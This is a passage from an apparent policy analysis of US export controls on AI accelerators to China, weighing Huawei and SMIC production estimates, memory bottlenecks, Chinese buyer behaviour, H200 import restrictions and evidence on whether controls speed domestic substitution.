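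The yield formula also suggests why Huawei made the 950's dies so small. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, only 18% of those dies would work, and a wafer would yield seven 910Cs instead of 25 of the 950s. Each 950 has a lower total processing performance than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s has more than twice as much as a wafer of 910Cs. McGuire took the 950's lower performance as a possible sign of trouble at SMIC. Smaller dies may just have been cheaper, although Huawei would have had less reason to choose them if SMIC's defect rate were low.

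Production time also affects these estimates when output is growing fast. JP Morgan analysts, quoted by 3DTested, allow six months from starting a wafer to finishing the chip and two more for packaging and assembly. On that schedule, wafers that SMIC starts after April become accelerators the following year. Epoch AI makes a similar allowance for memory and treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as levels reached only at the end of each year. Together, these two adjustments cut its estimate of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three-quarters.

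### The memory in Huawei's 2026 output

Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, because Huawei has other memory to draw on besides Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
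| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these chips have the arithmetic speed of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

A third of the chips, with about 43% of the computing power, depend on foreign memory that Huawei cannot lawfully replace. China had stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks by the end of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung delivered 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the American memory controls and the full compliance date. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of smuggling is much less certain, because it infers the quantity from unusually high revenue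 at two distributors.

The 950PR makes up the other half of the total, and SemiAnalysis did not foresee it. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Later that month Huawei announced the 950PR, which probably uses such memory and is meant for the inference stage that needs the least memory bandwidth. If Huawei ships the 750,000 it reportedly plans, the forecast was too low because Patel and colleagues treated the need for HBM as fixed. However, the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and a count in H100-equivalents does not reflect that difference.

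After 2026, output depends mostly on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects the company to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would then produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers, the share would be 3.2%. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power.

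Faster chips help little while memory is short. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It does twice as much arithmetic as the 950DT but needs twice as much memory. The same supply of memory is therefore enough for only half as many 960DTs, which together do the same amount of arithmetic as the 950DTs would.

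### SMIC's capacity in late 2026

Some analysts think processors are the tighter limit. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes Chinese chip designers competing for wafers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter.

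These company-wide figures are weak evidence about accelerators because they also cover SMIC's older chips. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, credited faster growth in AI-related orders. But the products Zhao named were supporting parts such as controllers and specialty memory.

The arithmetic suggests that Huawei should have enough wafers. At the yields in the example, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 4,400 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and think Huawei's own factories could add much more. Wafers would be the first input to run short only if capacity or yields were far below those figures, or if SMIC gave most of its capacity to other products. SMIC has a reason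 to do that, because small phone processors yield better.

Designers with less influence than Huawei may well be short of wafers. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, but the JP Morgan analysts expected SMIC to supply it with only 300,000 to 350,000 large chips. Analysts agree less about packaging. *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, by the market research firm TrendForce, counts it among the severely constrained technologies, while Epoch AI considers it a relative strength of China's. If packaging or processors run out before memory does, Epoch AI's forecasts are upper limits.

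In November 2026, Zhao, the SMIC executive, said that the supply of AI chips would stay tight into 2027 and that many customers could not get enough computing power. Memory supply would catch up with demand only in the middle or second half of 2028, according to the Thai news site RYT9. That forecast covers memory in general, so HBM could take more or less time.

### How the estimates compare

The US government has produced both the lowest and the highest estimates. In June 2025, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. In December, when President Trump approved sales of the H200, White House officials expected that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a press report quoted in a letter from the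 House Select Committee on China (2025). Tom's Hardware contrasted that estimate with Huawei's reported plan to make 600,000. The plan also included up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | up to 200,000 | — | — | Ascend production capacity |
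| Huawei's reported plan | about 300,000 | 600,000 | — | 910C only |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | — | For 2025, all Ascends, including foreign parts; for 2026, 910Cs with CXMT's memory |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | All Huawei AI chips |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | The same, on deliberately generous assumptions |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | — | All Ascends, including foreign memory and the 950PR |
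| White House | — | "a few million" | — | 910C production capacity |

The White House figure of 3 million is hard to defend as a count of finished accelerators. Each 910C takes eight stacks of HBM, so 3 million would need 24 million stacks, nearly twice the entire 2024 stockpile of foreign HBM, much of which Huawei had already used. The figure is more plausible as a count of processors, since Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory.

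Other high estimates are also of how many chips SMIC can fabricate. A report described by The Wire China forecast that SMIC would reach an output of 50,000 910Cs a month and make several million of the weaker 910B by 2027.

Huawei's sales forecast gives a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips. The company expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, that would be 600,000 chips. Spread over 1.5 million chips, the same revenue averages $8,000 each, which is possible if the 950PR is much cheaper or if Huawei keeps many chips for its own cloud service. Otherwise the estimate is too high.

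McGuire uses the high case to show that even generous assumptions leave Huawei far behind. Huawei would have about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Its chip output grows fivefold over those years, but its computing power grows only about threefold, because the 950 has a lower total processing performance than the 910C. McGuire also assumes Nvidia makes 50% more chips each year and moves to much faster models. In the median case, Huawei's share falls from under 3% in 2026 to 1% in 2027.

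These percentages are good evidence that Huawei cannot supply the world in Nvidia's place. They are less useful for judging foreign availability in China, because Chinese buyers need fewer chips than Nvidia sells worldwide and because the percentages exclude other Chinese makers. Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, about twice Huawei's number, though many were probably weaker than Huawei's best.

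### One million H200s against domestic output

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares Chinese output with the American chips that China might receive. The institute estimates that the volume cap in the January 2026 rule allows about 790,000 H200s, and at most about 1 million chips. A million would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China could produce in 2026.

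That ratio implies a domestic output of about 250,000 H200-equivalents, counting an H200 as one H100 because the two have the same arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese memory alone is close, at 200,000 to 240,000. A million H200s would be 1.1 times domestic output using Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for Huawei, and about eight times counting only the 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM. The smallest ratio best describes what China can use in 2026, while the largest is closer to what it could sustain if the stockpile were gone and slower memory were no substitute.

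### Copied programs and counted chips

Anyone could copy an encryption program, but each accelerator has to be manufactured. If China makes 1 million accelerators, a buyer who wants one more has to import it or go without.

Unlike software exports, chip exports also use up parts that other customers want. Nvidia's H200 uses six stacks of the same type of memory as its faster B200, which uses eight. If the supply of that memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China delays 75,000 B200s, and American customers lose 1.7 times the computing power that China gains. The Institute for Progress finds strong evidence of this trade-off for newly made H200s, but only weak evidence for those already in Nvidia's stock.

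Let N be the computing power that China needs in a year, D the amount its own makers supply, and X the amount that American companies would deliver if they were allowed to. Then:

amount denied = the smaller of X and N − D, or zero if D is at least N

For encryption, D could meet any N once a buyer had found one sound program. For accelerators, partial supply makes a control only partly ineffective. We assume that D is 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (Epoch AI's figure, rounded up to allow for Cambricon and others) and that X is 1 million H200s.

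| N, in H100-equivalents | N − D | A ban on H200s denies |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | nothing |
| 1.5 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| 5 million | 4 million | 1 million |

Evidence on commercial demand points to the lower half of the table. By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. Together with domestic supply, those orders suggest an N of about 3 million, although buyers sometimes over-order when they expect a shortage. Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. The same share of its 2026 output would be about 5 million H100-equivalents.

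Market shares are a poor substitute for production estimates. TrendForce (2026) expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. If domestic makers' sales stay at 900,000 chips while imports fall from 900,000 to 100,000, the domestic share rises from 50% to 90% with no increase in production.

X also depends on whether China lets the chips in. In December 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). If the Chinese government lets in no H200s, X is zero, and an American ban blocks only chips that China already refuses.

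### Military need and total need

Under Part 768, a quantity is sufficient for a controlled country if it meets the country's military needs. Neither McGuire nor Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators China's armed forces want, so the 100,000 in the table is an illustration. China could meet a need of that size in 2026 with the 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM, which are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. On this reading, the quantity criterion is already satisfied, even though Chinese companies may be short of millions of chips.

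People who favour the military measure can point to the old law's purpose of limiting a country's military potential. A government can send scarce chips to its armed forces first. If it does, refusing H200s to an online retailer takes nothing from the army, and an American company loses a sale. On the wider economy, the consultancy Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* similarly argues that China does not need to match Nvidia, only to have enough local computing power to keep its AI work going if foreign supply ends.

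McGuire says the controls are meant to maximise the American lead in AI, and therefore measures against total demand. McGuire thinks computing power is the only part of AI development where the United States is clearly ahead. The computing power used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s, divided among four large Chinese companies, would let each build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest operating at the end of 2025.

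More recent figures support the claim that China is short of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The two sides could agree on every production figure and still disagree about the control, because they are choosing different values of N. The value of N for military use is also less certain than it looks. An army that only runs existing models on its own data may need tens of thousands of accelerators, but if it needs models as good as the best American ones, somebody in China has to train them. For comparison, OpenAI alone had about 2 million H200-equivalents at the end of 2025, by the Institute for Progress's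 figures, roughly twice what China can make in 2026.

China might meet a need of that size by the end of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That would be several times OpenAI's 2025 stock, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

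## What buyers of AI accelerators do when they have a choice

Chinese companies pay several times the usual price for Nvidia chips and rent them in other countries, which they would have no reason to do if they could get an adequate substitute. Some also wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips. This behaviour is evidence about foreign availability that does not depend on specifications or production forecasts. But the Chinese government decides which chips companies may import, so low sales of American chips in China do not prove that buyers are content with domestic ones.

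### Market shares

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as telling the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. Huang was arguing that American companies had lost a market because of the controls, and he did not explain how Nvidia had measured its share.

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2025 differ. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes a figure of 55% from Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia and Huawei at roughly 40% each, and predicted 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026. In autumn 2026 Eric Xu of Huawei said that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that the claim rests on data Huawei gathered itself and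 that the company admitted such statistics are hard to collect.

| Source | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | about 95% | — | "Market share", with no unit |
| Hutong Research | 2025 | 55% | — | AI chips; number or value unclear |
| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | AI chips; number or value unclear |
| Bernstein | 2026 (forecast) | about 8% | about 50% | The same |
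| Huawei | 2026 | less than Huawei | more than Nvidia | Sales, from Huawei's own data |

Market share can vary greatly with the unit used to measure it. Suppose Chinese companies buy 40 H200s and 60 Ascend 950DTs, each with about half the H200's 8-bit speed. Nvidia's share is 40% of the chips but 57% of the computing power. Its share of revenue could be higher or lower, depending on prices. Different units may or may not explain why the two estimates for 2025 differ, but they are a reason not to combine figures from different sources into a single trend.

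Huawei's claim is still credible. The company expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia's H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in its second quarter and came to a few billion dollars in its third. Huawei has clearly gained customers, but these figures do not show how many of them would have chosen Nvidia.

### Prices and queues

Prices on the unofficial market are better evidence of what buyers want. In June 2026, *美管制難擋中企強勁需求* (TechNews, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan (about $600,000). By late November, sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

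These are asking prices, and the number of servers sold is unknown. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that resellers told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had run out and buyers had to settle for older chips. Part of the price increase also came from a US crackdown on smuggling, which reduced supply. But if buyers had had a close substitute, many would have switched to it as the price rose, and sellers could hardly have asked five times the American price.

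Old Nvidia hardware became more expensive too. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, found that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were converting gaming cards for AI work. Huawei's Ascend 910C is nominally two and a half times as fast as an A100. Someone who pays triple for the older chip either cannot get a 910C or does not want to move programs away from Nvidia's software. Under the legal test, the 910C would fail on quantity in the first case and on quality in the second.

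Quantity is part of the problem. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out there by late August and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The sellout is evidence for both sides. Customers evidently find the 910C good enough to buy, although official pressure to buy Chinese chips weakens that evidence, but Huawei cannot make enough of it.

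The largest sign of unmet demand is a set of orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card that US rules allow and that is weaker than the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). That sum is nearly three times what Huawei expected to earn from all its AI chips in the year.

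The three companies probably ordered more than they need. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*), and a customer who expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times what it needs. Even if the companies wanted only a tenth of what they ordered, they were ready to spend $3.5 billion on a second-rate American product in a year when Beijing was urging them to buy Chinese products.

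### Computing power from abroad

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips in other countries. Wang estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to them. Before the November 2026 rule restricted such services, the Institute for Progress projected that this offshore capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. One million is about as much as all Chinese makers together can produce in 2026. To replace the additional 1.8 million, Chinese companies would need about 3.6 million Ascend 950DTs, more than twice the number of Ascend chips of all kinds that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

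Nvidia's share of Chinese sales does not include chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, such as those a Beijing company might use in a Malaysian data centre. If nearly all the chips in the offshore centres are Nvidia's, Nvidia would supply close to 30% of Chinese firms' computing power even if there were no Nvidia chips in China.

Some offshore renting would happen without the controls. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has hundreds of millions of users outside China and would want data centres near them. But Chinese developers had also come to rely on rented capacity abroad to train leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Wang's 30% does not separate capacity for serving users abroad from capacity for training.

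Other chips reached China physically. iNews24's *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (2026), summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that one Malaysian company declared imports worth $4.6 billion from an American supplier of Nvidia servers in the year from December 2024. People familiar with the trade said that much of this went on to China, though that share is less certain than the declared total, which is fairly reliable. Smuggled and rented American chips do not count as foreign availability, but they are useful evidence because buyers took on the cost and legal risk of getting them when Chinese chips were on the market.

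The November rule gives an early indication of what happens when offshore supply shrinks. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% between mid-November and early December, 方 reports. In the United States, where chips were easier to get, the hourly rent fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19. If Ascend chips were a close substitute and plentiful, customers who expected to lose capacity abroad would have rented those, and B300 rents in China should hardly have moved. But a few weeks of prices from a thin market are weak evidence, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

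### What Tencent and Alibaba said

Both companies reported quarterly results in the week of the rule and distinguished between running models and training them. Tencent expected no effect on its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said it could run them on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). But its president, Martin Lau, said the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train, and added, "It sets everyone back in China."

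Executives have a reason to reassure investors, so Lau's admission of a delay is more informative than Mitchell's confidence. Mitchell's statement is still useful evidence because it was specific and fits what Chinese developers already do. They run models on domestic chips but train them mostly on Nvidia's.

Alibaba was more optimistic about training. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip unit, could already fully support training very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it benefits if investors believe him. Even if Wu is right about the chips' quality, Alibaba does not yet have enough of them, and he expected production to increase only in 2027 or 2028. He also said the new rule would affect the following year's products. Growth in cloud revenue, which had been 53% for AI and cloud together, could slow to 30–45%.

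Two weeks later the large companies were changing their budgets. According to unnamed sources cited by AsiaOne, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. This is substitution, but the sources also said that domestic factories could not keep up and that total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies would probably slow. If buyers could get equivalent chips in the quantities they wanted, they would switch suppliers and their total spending would stay about the same.

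Early purchases may be another reason Tencent's total falls. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times that of a year earlier.

Start-ups have fewer chips of their own to fall back on. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas capacity could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. It had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware, so it knew how to use the substitute, but it still depended on capacity abroad. The rule was only days old when Reuters reported the delay, so some of the delay probably had other causes.

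### The H200s that China did not take

The strongest evidence on the other side is that China turned down chips it could have bought. The United States began to allow H200 sales to China in January 2026 and had approved ten Chinese buyers by May. In July, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

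Beijing admitted the first deliveries case by case in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

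On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, adds that Nvidia left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

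The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with those sales. If each chip cost $30,000, 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion. The $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000, which is close to the number Beijing seems to have let in. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the sources overstated the number. Either way, China admitted far fewer H200s than the United States had licensed.

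Some people read this as proof that China no longer needs American chips. A government that leaves hundreds of thousands of H200s in a warehouse presumably thinks its companies can manage without them. But the purchases of a company under state direction cannot show whether it would have managed happily. The number of H200s a Chinese company receives is

the smallest of W, L, S and B

where W is the number it wants, L the number the United States licenses, S the number Nvidia will ship and B the number Beijing admits. If W, L and S are all 100,000 and B is 10,000, the company receives 10,000. It would receive the same number if it wanted only 10,000. While B is the smallest, sales reveal nothing about W except that it is at least as large as B.

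Other evidence suggests that W was well above B. The price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October. Small numbers of the chips were also entering through intermediaries, and companies wanted them enough to bid up the price.

Beijing's own instructions also don't imply that Chinese chips are adequate. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese processors for running models. The government knows more about Chinese chips than any foreign analyst, and it distinguished between training and running models, as Tencent did.

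Its refusal of the rest makes sense even if the H200 is the better chip, because every H200 that a Chinese company buys is a lost order for Huawei or Cambricon. Xu argues that although Ascend is slower than imported chips, nobody abroad can cut off its supply. Washington blocked the H20 in 2025 before reversing itself, and Nvidia's unexplained halt in November also supports Xu's point. A buyer may reasonably accept a worse chip for a more secure supply, but none of the four legal criteria compares the two sources on security of supply.

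While Beijing keeps H200s out of China, an American export ban on them has little effect. But Beijing could change its policy within weeks, whereas foreign availability depends on what another supplier can deliver.

### Huawei's exports

Buyers outside China do not have to follow Beijing's instructions. If the United States refuses them Nvidia chips, they could in principle turn to Huawei, and American companies would lose those markets without the controls keeping AI chips from the buyers. That could happen only if Huawei had chips to spare. According to ServerNews, Xu said in the autumn that the company could not meet demand even in China, put Chinese customers first and had no plans to expand abroad for now. It was supplying a limited number of foreign customers. The admission is credible because Xu would gain from making Huawei look like a serious rival to Nvidia abroad.

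Huawei's known approaches to foreign customers have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but the government withdrew the statement the next day. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend 910Bs to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal. In November the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips for each of two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain. Those buyers were not entirely free to choose either, because the approvals came with security conditions, and a company that also ordered from Huawei might have put its approval at risk.

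Huawei's total output in 2026 has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei exported every chip, it could replace only a small fraction of American supply, and each exported chip would make buyers in China wait longer. But an order of 3,000 chips would take only 0.2% of Huawei's estimated production for the year, and the company can also rent out computing power from its own clusters. Huawei can therefore offer an alternative to American chips to a government that wants one modest national data centre, but not to a country that wants to host the world's cloud companies.

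Whether such an alternative defeats a control depends on the control's purpose. The November rule covers Malaysia mainly because chips sent there may end up in China or be used by Chinese companies. Ascend chips in Malaysia would do little to defeat that purpose, since Chinese companies can already buy them at home. They would matter much more if the United States were restricting sales to limit Malaysia's own computing power or to make the country accept American conditions.

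## Evidence on whether export controls speed up foreign substitutes

Under the legal test for foreign availability, officials look at what a buyer can get elsewhere now, but a control also affects what other companies will make later. If Huawei improves its chips with money from customers who would have preferred Nvidia, the control has caused some of the foreign supply that later counts against it.

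A chip factory that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk its output on a local one. When it loses access to the foreign machine, the local maker gains a customer, revenue to spend on research, and feedback from engineers who run its machine every day, which is hard to get any other way. American Affairs argues that without the controls, Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools. It expects that by 2028 every new factory in China will be able to operate with half its tools made domestically. For AI chips, much of the feedback comes through software. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Engineers who do such work find out which routines are missing or slow.

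Controls can also hold local makers back by cutting off foreign inputs they need. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy critical American subcomponents and hire American experts. Foreign toolmakers also trained Chinese factories to use their machines and sometimes helped them develop advanced processes. For example, a scanner company with guaranteed customers still can't deliver scanners without a suitable laser. Whether a control speeds up substitution therefore depends on whether the local maker is held back more by a lack of customers or a lack of inputs.

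### The case that controls create competitors

Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the chip controls "a failure" in Taipei in May 2025. He said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster (Fortune, 2025). Huang knows the Chinese market well but also wants to sell there, so his claim needs independent support.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that chip controls give Chinese companies a stronger incentive to develop substitutes and a larger market for them, while American companies lose revenue that would have paid for their next products. ITIF's main example is Huawei, which had TSMC make its Ascend 910 in 2019, then moved production to mainland China after the US restrictions and had the 910B by 2022. But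 according to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made much of the silicon for later 910Bs. This weakens the example, because some of Huawei's progress came from getting around the controls rather than replacing what they blocked.

ITIF supports the allied controls on advanced chipmaking machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Others think the tool controls have backfired too. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad unilateral controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools. Chinese factories replace them with domestic tools and tools from third countries, so American toolmakers lose customers who might not return even if the controls ended.

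### China's plans before the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools well before the main export controls of 2022. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A technical roadmap from September 2015, quoted in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, called for domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025 and of EUV machines before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

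If the reports about Aishengna are right, China began producing immersion machines in mid-2026, at least a year and a half after the deadline set in 2015. The controls evidently did not put China ahead of its original plan, but they may still have sped up the work, since the plan was probably too optimistic. In September 2024 Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials.

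CSIS also points to solar cells and electric cars. The United States did not restrict exports of the equipment for making solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers and employees who later worked for its competitors. These cases show that China can build a leading industry without export controls to spur it, but not how fast it would have done so under controls.

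In a thought experiment from the same analysis, the United States offers China unlimited nuclear submarines, and China buys some, copies them and keeps building its own. The comparison fits the Chinese government, which wants its own supply whatever the United States sells, but it fits chip factories less well because they buy tools to make money. The controls pushed these reluctant customers towards domestic suppliers.

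Companies also reacted to controls that did not yet apply to them. In 2018 the United States cut off sales of American chips to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. The next year the memory maker YMTC, which no significant US export control covered at the time, began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time. The case supports Huang's view that controls motivate substitution, but it also suggests that lifting a particular control would do little to reduce the motive. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Beijing will keep subsidising domestic chips because it knows Washington could restrict access again at any time.

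The controls imposed since 2018 may have sped up China's development of substitutes, but lifting them now would not necessarily slow it down. If it would not, the stimulus to Chinese industry is no longer a strong argument for lifting them.

Research spending is one indicator of whether export controls sped up substitution. CSIS found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had grown extremely fast since 2015. Growth slowed somewhat after 2021 but stayed high. One possible explanation is that the early controls increased demand for Chinese tools without cutting off foreign parts, while the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut off parts when demand was already near its maximum. CSIS says its data cannot prove this. The data also exclude SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which matter most for lithography.

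Newer sales figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2022 controls held back Chinese toolmakers as a group. Domestic tools' share of Chinese factories' equipment purchases more than tripled in the three years to 2025. Part of that increase may reflect earlier stockpiling of foreign machines, which left factories needing to buy fewer of them.

### Studies of Chinese companies

Economists have tried to separate the effect of controls from other changes in China. They usually compare how affected companies changed after a control with how similar unaffected companies changed over the same years.

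*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a control on particular goods. It examines a June 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them before it took effect. Using data through 2013, the study compares companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

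The affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and their imports from the whole world fell by 55.4%. Other foreign suppliers did not make up the shortfall. The companies' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. Their sales fell by 3.4%.

The results for domestic suppliers matter more for foreign availability, since these companies might make the substitute. Their patent applications related to the restricted goods rose by 361%, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per company a year, which implies a rise from about two applications a year per hundred companies to about nine.

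There are several reasons for caution:

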